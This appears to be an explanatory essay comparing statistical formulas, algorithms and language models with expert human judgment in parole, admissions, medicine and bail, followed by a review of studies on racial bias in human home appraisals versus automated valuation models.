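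A tie by this rule can still matter to the people affected. If a formula is right 58% of the time and the staff 50%, the study counts as a tie, yet in an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year the formula would make 8,000 fewer errors. Grove and Meehl credit ties to the formula because it usually costs less. Lower cost is a good reason to use a formula, but it doesn't make the decisions more accurate.

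In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published the second meta-analysis, which covered predictions in counseling and mental health. Their strictest set of studies gave 48 comparisons. Formulas were more accurate in 52% of them, experts were more accurate in 10%, and the rest were close. Using a formula improved accuracy by 13% on average. Both reviews drew on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent samples would be.

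The third, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), combined 25 separate samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. It averaged the correlations between each side's predictions and what later happened, instead of counting wins or setting a threshold for a tie.

| Outcome predicted | Formula | Experts |
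|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap was widest for job performance, the outcome employers care about most. The formula's correlation with performance was more than 50% higher than the experts', even though the experts knew the job and the organization and often had more information about the applicants. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires three in ten applicants and relies on judgment to combine the evidence loses about a quarter of the benefit its selection system could bring. The formula was still a weak guide, since a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in performance. When the researchers applied their strictest correction for formulas doing better on the data used to build them,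 the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes.

### Crude formulas

Formulas can outperform experts even when their weights have not been statistically tuned. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tried to predict faculty ratings of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, made on a five-point scale. He used each student's entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity, all known at admission. Putting these on a common scale and adding them up gave a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings. A formula with weights fitted to the data reached 0.38 on new cases, and the admissions committee's average rating reached 0.19.

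The committee's figure deserves less confidence than it usually gets. A change in the committee's rating scale left Dawes with only 23 students for that comparison, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.55. The finding that equal weights did at least as well as fitted ones is stronger. Fitted weights pick up accidents in the sample, and Dawes reports that they need about 15 to 20 cases for each fact before they do better than equal weights. A small organization with few records may therefore do better by choosing the right facts and weighting them equally.

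A formula built from an expert's own judgments can even outperform the expert. A researcher records the expert's judgments on many cases, works out how much weight the expert seems to give each fact, and then applies those weights to every case. In a study by Nancy Wiggins and Eileen Kohen, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and the formula modeled on each judge was more accurate than the judge. Goldberg found the same for 26 of his 29 judges. The formula uses no information that the expert lacks, so its advantage must come from applying the expert's own policy consistently.

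Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas that copied their judgments classified 72% correctly. Goldberg then reanalyzed the data after adjusting badly skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the formulas beat the officers they copied. The dispute shows that even a crude formula depends on someone preparing the numbers sensibly.

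People also have to choose the facts that a formula uses. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated particular features of each and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the features did predict survival. The formula worked only because the doctors had noticed the features that mattered.

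### Newer studies

Later research has moved from adding up points to machine learning, and it has paid more attention to the difference between false positives and false negatives. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that differences between doctors and diagnostic rules probably came from where each drew the line between sick and healthy. Burgess's table has the same problem, because moving the cutoff from seven points to ten changes which forecasts the score makes better than the experts.

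In the best-known modern version of his experiment, published in 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They showed several hundred people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, according to Scientific American. The participants, who had no background in criminal justice, averaged 62%, as Chicago Booth reports, and a formula using only age and past convictions did slightly better than COMPAS. When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers of 20 people on each defendant, the group was right 67% of the time.

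The pooled result is one of the few in this literature in which a group of people outperformed the machine, though only by a small margin. It also slightly overstates how well people would do in practice, because participants learned after each guess whether they had been right, and judges seldom do. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment, but their further tests under different conditions suggested that algorithms may still have an advantage, at least over untrained people.

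Few studies have compared formulas directly with working judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, draws on more than thirty studies of how human judges behave but only seven that compare people with machines, including Dressel and Farid's.

Language models can also be tested on the open-ended questions that Meehl left to experts, and there the experts have done better. *EuroExec* (2026), published in August, found that frontier language models fell short of expert judgment on the kinds of decisions European executives make. Unlike parole and exam grades, business decisions often don't produce an outcome that anyone can check, and a machine is unlikely to beat experts when experts supply the measure.

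### Where the experts won

The eight studies in which experts beat the formula in Grove and Meehl's count had nothing obvious in common, such as a field or profession. Across the collection, the clinicians' experience made little or no difference. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight to chance and to the extra information that experts often had, which is plausible for eight scattered results out of 136. Experts also came out ahead in only one of the 25 samples in Kuncel's collection. In that sample of 38 students, faculty predictions correlated 0.74 with later achievement, against 0.54 for the formula.

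Intensive care provides stronger evidence in favor of experts. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies in which physicians and scoring systems both predicted, within a day of admission, which patients would die. The physicians were more accurate. The review compared them by diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a death forecast among patients who die divided by the odds among those who survive. The physicians' ratio was 1.92 times as high, with a margin of error from 1.19 to 3.08. If a scoring system catches 70% of deaths and wrongly predicts death for 10% of survivors, a physician with that advantage would catch about 82% of deaths at the same rate of false alarms.

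The physicians may have had an advantage because they could see the patient, while a scoring system gets only the measurements its designers chose. Their forecasts may also have been self-fulfilling, if they held back treatment from patients they expected to die. The result still matters to a hospital, which has to choose between physicians who see the patient and a score that doesn't. But physicians and scores were both only moderately accurate, and the review concluded that predictions this early were of limited use for decisions about care.

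### Which people the formulas beat

Meehl complained in 1954 that "the clinician is a shadowy figure". Many of the studies said little about the experts' skill, and only five reported results for each expert separately. Some of the experts whose results were reported did about as well as the formula. In Henry Chauncey's 1936 comparison of predictions of Harvard freshmen's grades, one of three members of the dean's office did slightly better than the equation. In a larger study by Richard Melton, three of 14 counselors had smaller errors than the formula, but the differences were not significant.

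Meehl doubted that formulas should be compared with the best expert, because the expert who did best in a single round may only have been lucky. Researchers would have to follow the same experts over several rounds to find out.

Most of the studies compared formulas with single professionals who weighed the facts in their heads, without a checklist or a second opinion. Often these professionals did not make the actual decision. Burgess tested the score against psychiatrists, but the parole board decided who went free. The studies therefore mainly compare formulas with current human practice, and only approximately. A counselor who knows that a researcher will check every prediction may also take more care than one with many students waiting.

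No formula came close to the perfection standard. There is less evidence on the best achievable human process, though more than the usual summaries suggest. In Phyllis Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, psychiatric staff made their forecasts at a joint conference. A 30-item scale classified 81% of 343 patients correctly, compared with 45% for the conference, even though the staff also judged how the treatment had turned out, which probably helped them.

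In four of Kuncel's 25 samples the human prediction was a group judgment, and in four more the assessors could revise their ratings after a discussion. The formula had the higher correlation in all eight. In one of them, a sample of 141 people, the group's predictions correlated 0.16 with job performance and the formula's correlated 0.28.

Those groups talked before they settled on an answer, so their answers weren't the independent judgments that Olivier Sibony recommends. The Oregon committee's averaged ratings may have come close, but they are based on 23 students. Dressel and Farid's pooled guesses come closer, but their participants were amateurs. In the agency example, then, the studies mostly compare the machine with the present staff, and rarely with a reformed process.

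People could apply these formulas by hand, which complicates the comparison. A clerk computed Sarbin's equation from two numbers per student, and any parole officer could have added up Burgess's points with a pencil. An office that trained its staff to fill out such a score and follow it would still be using a human process, and an inexpensive one.

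## Why do formulas usually win, and when does the reason fail?

Burgess and Sarbin built their formulas from different facts and in different ways, but each formula gives the same answer whenever the recorded facts are the same. Recht uses this property to explain why formulas do so well. He shows that if we judge predictions by their average success, the best possible prediction is a fixed rule applied to the recorded facts. An expert who departs from that rule without knowing anything more can only do worse.

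### The argument from averages

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will relapse within a year. Recht's argument then has three steps:

1. Sort the patients into groups whose recorded facts are identical. A rule that uses only those facts has to give everyone in a group the same prediction, p.
2. Give each prediction a penalty that depends on what happened to the patient. Any penalty will do, as long as everyone agrees on it in advance.
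3. Average the penalties over all the patients.

If N is the total number of patients, n is the number in one group and q is the share of that group who relapse, the average penalty is the sum, over all the groups, of

(n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

Here S(p, 1) is the penalty for predicting p when the patient relapses, and S(p, 0) is the penalty when the patient doesn't. Changing the prediction for one group doesn't affect the others, so the best overall rule uses the best p for each group. Only q inside the brackets depends on the patients, so under a given penalty, the best prediction for a group depends only on its relapse rate.

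A common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a relapse counting as 1 and no relapse as 0. A prediction of 0.7 gets 0.3² = 0.09 if the patient relapses and 0.7² = 0.49 if not. If every patient in a group gets the same prediction p, and a fraction q of them relapse, the group's average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

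In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with identical records, 70 relapse. The table compares a formula with three imaginary experts, and lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.7 for everyone | 0.21 |
| Expert with no extra knowledge | 0.5 for half, 0.9 for the other half | 0.25 |
| Expert who knows ten patients who won't relapse | 0 for those ten, 0.78 for the rest | 0.16 |
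| Expert who wrongly thinks ten ordinary patients won't relapse | 0 for those ten, 0.78 for the rest | 0.26 |

The expert with no extra knowledge is right on average, because guesses of 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.7. The additional penalty of 0.04 is the variance, or noise, of those guesses. Noise is also why Goldberg's formulas could outperform the judges they copied.

Recht points out some limits to the argument. Nobody knows a group's relapse rate until afterwards, so a forecaster has to use the rate among earlier patients and hope it still holds. A particular formula can also be bad, for example if it uses too few facts or useless ones.

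### The broken leg

In Meehl's best-known example, Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the prediction to almost zero, but a table of his past Fridays still gives 90%.

The expert in the table who scores 0.16 has in effect spotted ten broken-leg cases. Meehl accepted that experts might do this, but he said someone should count how often they are right when they say a case is different, and should ignore them if their record on those cases is worse than the formula's. As he put it, "always the actuary will have the final word". If three of the ten patients relapse after all, the expert's score is 0.20, which is still better than the formula's. If four relapse, it is 0.22, which is worse.

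From 2016 to 2020, bail judges in a US city saw an algorithm's recommendation for each defendant and could overrule it. They overruled 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so that judges would not look better just for releasing fewer people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. On average, the rate of misconduct among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm.

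The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight on relevant facts it didn't use, such as drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The less accurate judges reacted to irrelevant events, releasing fewer people in their next sessions after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a violent felony while on release. These figures depend on estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved, so they are less certain than a simple count. But they suggest that a small share of judges can reliably spot when a fact the algorithm doesn't use should change the decision.

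An expert can also know something useful and still be less accurate overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) covers 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The doctors hospitalized 86% of the patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it, so they were right 55% of the time. Hospitalizing everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with the doctors' 99%.

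The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts in the score, and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors hospitalized one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed to stay. This was true of 44 pairs. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the swaps should have reduced errors about as often as they increased them. Instead, they increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in two. The doctors must have known something that the score leaves out, perhaps whether a patient was taking blood thinners. A formula with access to more of the medical record might capture some of that knowledge.

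Doctors' hunches about sick children have a weaker record. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* found that a gut feeling that something was wrong was associated with a later hospital stay, but the association disappeared after adjusting for wheezing and labored breathing. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections* found that a doctor's sense of reassurance predicted that a child had no serious infection, while a sense of alarm was of limited value, especially when it came from a trainee. Urbane, Petrosina and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Clinical Signs at Presentation and Clinician's Non-analytical Reasoning in Prediction Models*, treated both feelings as possible inputs to a formula. This is a practical way to follow Meehl's advice, because once a doctor writes down a hunch, a statistician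 can test how useful it is.

### Is the contest rigged?

Recht calls Meehl's comparison a "rigged game" because people who agree to judge by averages have already agreed, perhaps without noticing, that a statistical rule is best. He calls this "metrical determinism".

He is right when both sides have the same facts. But in most of the studies that Grove and his colleagues collected, the experts had more facts than the formula, so the algebra doesn't determine in advance who wins. The expert who scores 0.16 would beat the formula in such a contest. Real experts usually lost or tied because their extra facts were of little use or because they used them badly, which is an empirical finding about people that could have turned out differently.

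A comparison of safety could instead judge by the worst case. If the clinic cares only about the largest penalty on any single patient, 0.5 becomes the best prediction. Its penalty is never more than 0.25, while predicting 0.7 risks a penalty of 0.49. Predicting 0.5 is still a fixed rule, and an expert without extra facts still can't beat it.

Another alternative is to judge predictions by the decisions they lead to. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) objects that clinical researchers usually treat prediction as a goal in itself instead of asking whether it leads to better treatment. Suppose a treatment is worth its side effects only if the chance of relapse is at least 60%. An expert who predicts 0.95 for all 100 patients has a Brier score of 0.27, much worse than the formula's 0.21, but both lead doctors to treat everyone. The noisy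 expert scores better than the first expert, at 0.25, but would leave 50 patients untreated, 35 of whom would relapse. A study that reports only Brier scores would rank these two experts in the wrong order. Recht's algebra allows for this, since the penalty can be the harm done by the decision, but a formula that wins on one penalty may lose on another.

The harm a decision causes is harder to learn from records than the accuracy of a forecast. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) highlights the legal scholar Sonja Starr's argument that predicting whether someone will reoffend under present conditions is different from predicting how a longer sentence would change that risk. A court's records show what happened after the sentence the judge chose, but not what would have happened after a different one.

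Some critics reject averages altogether. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes in his own life make it certain that he will or that he won't. Ten years later the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar objection in medicine. If every patient is unique, he said, then doctors have no basis for choosing a treatment either, because they also rely on what happened to earlier patients. Hill's answer is convincing about prediction, but it doesn't address moral objections to treating people as members of a group.

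Comparing safety across many decisions requires adding up the harms, so the choice is how much weight to give each one. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* describes a study in which acting on doctors' gut feelings could have caught two of six seriously ill children they had missed, but would also have raised 44 false alarms. If all errors count equally, acting on the feeling is worse, because it increases the number of errors from 6 to 48. It is safer if missing a seriously ill child is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm.

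### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts can be superb at some tasks, which seems to conflict with Meehl's results. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied people who judge well under pressure, such as the commanders of fire crews. They spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that people can trust an expert's intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

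Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviews about particular cases revealed the cues they were using. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at other hospitals could then learn these cues. Stock picking fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would get typhoid because he was infecting them by checking their tongues with unwashed hands.

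Experts' confidence is a poor guide to their skill, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise looking at the task and the expert's training. They cite a review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, admissions officers, court judges and people who select staff. Doctors and nurses were on both lists. Meehl and his successors drew many of their comparisons from the fields where Shanteau found experts weakest, so the formulas' record probably overstates how well they would do against experts in general.

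Formulas have their largest advantage over people in unpredictable fields, where the cues are weak and people use them inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein add tasks such as driving an airport train, which are so predictable that a person fails only through lapses of attention.

### What a formula needs

Kahneman and Klein also list what a formula requires. Its designers must be confident that they have the right facts, and they need an outcome they can measure reliably, a set of similar past cases, enough benefit to justify the expense, and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete.

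Open-ended questions fail these tests because they have no fixed list of answers, so no one can count how often each answer succeeds. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. A formula can rank plans only after someone has thought of them.

An outcome that is hard to measure can distort the comparison even when a study reports precise numbers. The emergency-room study counted patients as needing hospital care if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back within 30 days. If doctors admitted someone, watched them overnight and found nothing, the study counted the admission as an error, although a careful doctor might make the same choice again. Part of the doctors' low accuracy therefore comes from this definition.

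The argument depends on group rates, which can change with conditions. Suppose a new drug cuts the relapse rate in the example from 70 in 100 to 50. A formula that still predicts 0.7 now scores 0.29. An expert who knew about the drug could beat it by lowering the prediction to 0.5, which would score 0.25. But experts can also be slow to update. If the noisy expert kept guessing 0.5 and 0.9, they would score 0.33.

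### How quickly rules age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of machine learning model on 32 datasets covering weather, flight delays, share prices and waiting times at clinics. They trained each model on a year of data and tested it on later dates. Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset, even though the researchers excluded data with abrupt changes. One neural network worked well for about a year and then got much worse, while a simpler model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the errors became more variable, which a monthly average would hide. The study had no human forecasters, so it can't show whether an old model is worse than a person.

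Medical formulas also become less reliable over time. For *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues trained three models on 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals to predict death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days. They followed the models through more than 1.5 million operations over the next ten years. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of cases in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, and all three models drifted. A monitoring system that corrected the predictions whenever they became inaccurate adjusted the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. These corrections sometimes widened the gaps in performance between Black and white patients or between men and women. The paper also describes a faster failure during the coronavirus pandemic, when the mix of patients changed so much that one sepsis model raised 43% more alerts and its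 hospital temporarily switched it off.

An outdated formula is sometimes easy to correct. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive care from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes a change in the overall level of risk from a change in how much each fact about a patient matters. A statistician can correct for a change in the overall level by adjusting one number, but has to rebuild the formula if those weights change. In the Polish data, 15 of 37 facts had a significantly different association with death in different periods, yet the model still ranked patients about as well as before because the changes partly cancelled out. Its main fault was predicting too many deaths in the last fifth of the period.

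A formula that beats the staff when an agency buys it may lose to them a few years later. Recht notes that technology companies retrain their systems constantly, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades.

### What language models change

Meehl's formulas needed someone to turn each case into numbers. Language models can read doctors' notes, letters and transcripts, so many more facts now count as recorded. In Recht's argument, each useful new fact splits a group into smaller ones and lowers the best possible score (lower is better). If the notes identify the ten patients who won't relapse, a rule can score 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the old formula.

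Splitting groups also leaves fewer past cases in each. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted 2,893 bleeding patients by nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Grouping by a page of notes on each patient would put every patient in a group of one, so there would be no group rate to calculate. A language model then has to generalize from cases that are similar but not identical, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that it will do this well.

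In some ways a language model is closer to Meehl's clinician than to his formula. It combines facts in a way that nobody can write down as a rule, and it may answer differently when asked the same question twice. Averaging many runs removes much of that noise. But seventy years of studies in which simple formulas beat human judgment are only weak evidence that a language model will too. The model needs to be tested on the task itself, including on the cases where its answer differs from a simple table's.

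Language models can also answer open-ended questions, so Meehl's reason for leaving those to people has weakened. But the answers are still hard to score, and a model still can't take account of facts that nobody has recorded, such as a broken leg. Cameras and microphones could record some of what a doctor sees and hears.

Changing conditions also remain a problem, but a clinic can now tell a language model that a new drug has cut relapses, while a table of past rates stays wrong until someone revises it. The clinic would still need outcomes from patients who have taken the drug to check that the model adjusts its predictions by the right amount.

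## Are automated valuations less biased than human appraisers?

Meehl's comparisons of experts and formulas worked because both could be checked against a later outcome that neither had produced, such as a student's grades. House valuations often can't be checked this way. Lenders pay licensed appraisers to estimate what a home would sell for, and many also use an automated valuation model (AVM), software that estimates the price from data on sales and home characteristics. When an owner refinances a mortgage and stays in the home, there is no sale price to show which estimate was closer.

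### How each side reaches a price

A lender needs a valuation because the house is its security if the borrower stops paying. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 and the lender will lend 80% of the home's value, or $240,000. If the appraisal is only $285,000, US lenders generally have to base the loan on that lower figure. The loan falls to $228,000, and the buyer has to find another $12,000, renegotiate or give up the purchase.

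*Appraisal and Gender* (Conklin, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes the appraiser's work as a series of judgments. The appraiser chooses recent sales of similar homes, adjusts each price for differences from the home being valued, and decides how much weight to give each sale. Suppose three similar homes sold for $310,000, $295,000 and $320,000. The appraiser subtracts $10,000 from the first for its extra bathroom, adds $9,000 to the second because it is smaller, and subtracts $14,000 from the third for its new kitchen. The adjusted prices are $300,000, $304,000 and $306,000. If the first home is the closest match and gets half the weight, with the rest split equally, the valuation is $302,500. Another appraiser might choose different sales or deduct $15,000 for the bathroom, so valuations of the same home vary.

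An AVM does a similar job by a fixed rule. The hedonic model, a simple kind, uses past sales to estimate what buyers pay for an extra bedroom, a larger lot or a better location, and adds up the amounts. Commercial AVMs are more elaborate, and their sellers keep the details secret. US law forbids lenders from basing loans on a model that uses the owner's race, though a model that uses location can pick up much of the same information. An AVM also can't detect a leaking roof, which an appraiser who visits the house would probably notice.

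Home purchases are a poor test of appraisers because the lender usually sends them the sales contract, and appraisals tend to match or exceed the contract price. Comparing appraisals and AVMs with recent sale prices therefore gives appraisers an unfair advantage. A refinancing has no contract price. The appraiser also usually meets the owner, who lives in the house, whereas appraisers working on a purchase seldom meet the buyer.

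### 222,269 refinanced homes

Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?*, studied 222,269 refinance loans made between 2000 and 2007 by New Century Financial, a large lender to people with weak credit. The lender's files recorded each owner's race and each appraiser's name, from which the researchers inferred the appraiser's race. They matched the loans to automated valuations that a vendor produced after the period ended, so the appraisers could not have seen them. The vendor used only information from before each loan closed.

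The researchers divided each appraisal by the AVM value for the same home. The raw averages were most favorable to Black owners, whose appraisals were 12% higher than the AVM value, compared with 9% for White owners, 7% for Hispanic owners and 5% for Asian owners.

The order changed when the researchers compared similar properties that the same appraiser valued in the same ZIP code and year. The ratio was then 0.9 percentage points lower for Black owners than for White owners and 0.7 points lower for Hispanic owners, while the difference for Asian owners was too small to distinguish from zero. On a home appraised at the average $278,000, a Black owner would lose about $2,300 in value and could take out almost $1,800 less in cash.

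The appraiser's race made little difference. Compared with White owners who had White appraisers, Black owners received valuations 0.8 points lower from White appraisers and 0.6 points lower from Black appraisers, and the two figures are statistically indistinguishable. Hispanic owners received about equally low valuations from White and Hispanic appraisers. These results don't suggest that a more diverse profession would close the gap, though it may be desirable for other reasons.

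Appraisals for home purchases showed no systematic bias against minority buyers. Only about 2% came in below the agreed price, and among loans that went ahead, low appraisals were slightly less common for Black and Hispanic buyers than for White buyers. But a low appraisal cut a White buyer's chance of getting a loan by 13.2 percentage points, and a Black buyer's by 8.1 points more than that.

### Is the appraiser too low or the model too high?

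The ratio shows how the appraiser's value differs from the AVM's, but not how far either is from the true value. Three different situations would all produce the 0.9-point gap. In the hypothetical figures below, a White owner and a Black owner have homes that would each sell for $300,000, and both the AVM and the appraiser value the White owner's home at exactly $300,000.

| What happens to the Black owner's home | AVM | Appraiser | Ratio |
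|---|---|---|---|
| The appraiser undervalues it | $300,000 | $297,300 | 0.991 |
| The AVM overvalues it by missing a worn roof | $302,700 | $300,000 | 0.991 |
| Both undervalue it, the appraiser by more | $294,000 | $291,400 | 0.991 |

The AVM is less biased in the first and third rows, and the appraiser is less biased in the second. If both undervalued the home by the same percentage, the ratio would be exactly 1 and would not show the bias, because the AVM is both one of the methods being compared and the benchmark.

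Conklin and colleagues tested the second row on the same lender's loans. New Century's files did not describe the condition of the homes, so the researchers adjusted for the home's age and for facts about the owners that probably correlate with condition, such as income, assets and years in the house. The gaps for Black and Hispanic owners shrank markedly. For Black owners, the gap almost disappeared when the appraiser was a woman but persisted when the appraiser was a man. This suggests that part of the original gap came from poor repair that appraisers noticed and the AVM did not account for. But the adjustment could also hide some bias, because if appraisers mark a home down when the owner seems poor, adjusting for income removes that effect from the measured gap.

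Ambrose and colleagues tested the third row with about 137,000 purchases, for which they knew both the price and the AVM value. Black buyers paid about 2% more than White buyers for homes with the same AVM value, property type, ZIP code and year. The researchers took this as evidence that the AVM undervalued Black-owned homes. They used the purchases to build an equation to predict sale prices and applied it to every refinanced home. When they divided the appraisals by the predicted price instead of the AVM value, the gap grew to 3.6 points for Black owners and 2 points for Hispanic owners.

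| Yardstick and adjustments | Black owners | Hispanic owners |
|---|---|---|
| AVM, raw averages | 3 points higher than White owners | 2 points lower |
| AVM, same area, year, property type and appraiser | 0.9 lower | 0.7 lower |
| Predicted sale price, same adjustments | 3.6 lower | 2.0 lower |
| Predicted sale price, Conklin and colleagues | 3.3 to 3.8 lower | 2.6 lower |

Correcting for AVM undervaluation probably doesn't fully explain the larger gaps. Hispanic buyers paid slightly less than the AVM value implied, so the correction should have reduced the Hispanic gap, yet the gap nearly tripled. The likely cause is that the equation treats a home with an AVM value 10% above its neighbor's as worth only about 6% more, which raises the predicted price of homes at the cheap end of each ZIP code. If Hispanic owners tend to have those homes, their appraisals will look lower compared with the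 predicted prices. Some of the increase for Black owners probably has the same cause, since the 2% correction is smaller than the 2.7-point rise.

That adjustment may be right, because a very low AVM value is often partly a mistake. But the 2% premium could mean either that the AVM undervalued the homes Black buyers chose or that Black buyers paid more than White buyers would have paid for the same homes. *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* (Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues, 2024) describes racial differences in what people pay for homes as among the best-documented disparities in American housing. If Black buyers overpaid, the equation predicts too high a price for their refinanced homes and exaggerates the appraisers' bias.

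Guo (2025), in *Racial Disparity in Appraisals*, avoided some of these problems by following US homes through successive refinancings from 2002 to 2007. Comparing a home with itself controls for features that don't change, such as its layout and lot. Guo found no evidence that minority owners received lower appraisals than White owners for homes of similar quality. Guo also compared appraisals with the market values predicted by a hedonic model, and found that appraisals were no more likely to fall below the predicted value for Black owners than for White owners.

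The second test conflicts less with Ambrose's results than it seems to. It measures how often appraisals are low, and a one-point shift in the average might barely change that rate in years when most appraisals were inflated. Ambrose and colleagues also found that Black owners were no more likely than White owners to get an appraisal more than 20% below the AVM. The averages still conflict, however. Even Guo's method doesn't fully account for a home's condition, because upkeep can change between refinancings.

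The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, has argued that bias among appraisers is not widespread. AppraisersBlogs' *Racial Bias by Appraisers Is Uncommon & Not Systemic* reports figures, apparently from AEI, that compare human appraisals with appraisal waivers, in which a refinancing goes ahead without an appraiser's visit. Values from appraisals were 0.8% lower than values from waivers for White owners and 1.4% lower for Black owners, a difference of 0.6 points. But the true figure for Black owners could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% higher to 3.2% lower, so the comparison can't exclude a racial gap of two points. Owners who qualify for a waiver may also have different homes from owners who don't. The blog is for appraisers and openly welcomes the result.

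All of these gaps are smaller than the 9% by which the average appraisal exceeded the AVM. If the AVM was roughly right, appraisers overvalued almost everyone's home, and their valuations were slightly more accurate for Black owners than for comparable White owners. The lower valuation hurts an owner who wants cash, but it may not hurt one who would struggle to repay a larger loan, and it doesn't hurt the lender. Whether the lower valuation counts as an error therefore depends on what the valuation is for.

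### Purchases since the rules changed

The New Century loans were made when mortgage brokers could choose the appraiser and stop sending work to one whose valuations they disliked. In 2009 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, adopted a code that separated appraisers from the staff who sell loans, and Congress put its principles into law the next year. Current human practice therefore differs from what Ambrose and colleagues measured. Appraisals came in below the agreed price in about 2% of purchases in the New Century files, compared with 9% of purchases in a study of 2018 to 2020 by Jackson, an economist at the OCC, a US bank regulator.

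More recent studies of purchases do find differences by race. Grodzicki and colleagues at the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, studied appraisals from 2015 to 2019. Appraisals were 66% more likely to fall below the contract price in a neighborhood where half the residents were Black than in one with no Black residents. The difference fell to about 23% after they adjusted for the property, the comparable sales, the individual appraiser, the neighborhood and the local market.

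An unobserved factor might still have affected both a neighborhood's racial mix and its appraisals. To address this, the researchers used only the part of today's racial mix that the 1970 census predicts, assuming that conditions half a century ago would not directly affect how an appraisal compares with a price agreed last month. The difference was then 13%, which raises the share of low appraisals from roughly 8.3% to 9.4%. That assumption could fail if a neighborhood's history affects how fast its prices are changing now.

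The effect mostly disappeared when appraisers had worked in the neighborhood before, or when other appraisers had recently valued many homes there. General experience did not help. Grodzicki and colleagues conclude that appraisers use race as a stand-in for information they lack. This is still discrimination, but a lender could reduce it by hiring appraisers who know the area. A comparison of AVMs with the best achievable human process should include such appraisers.

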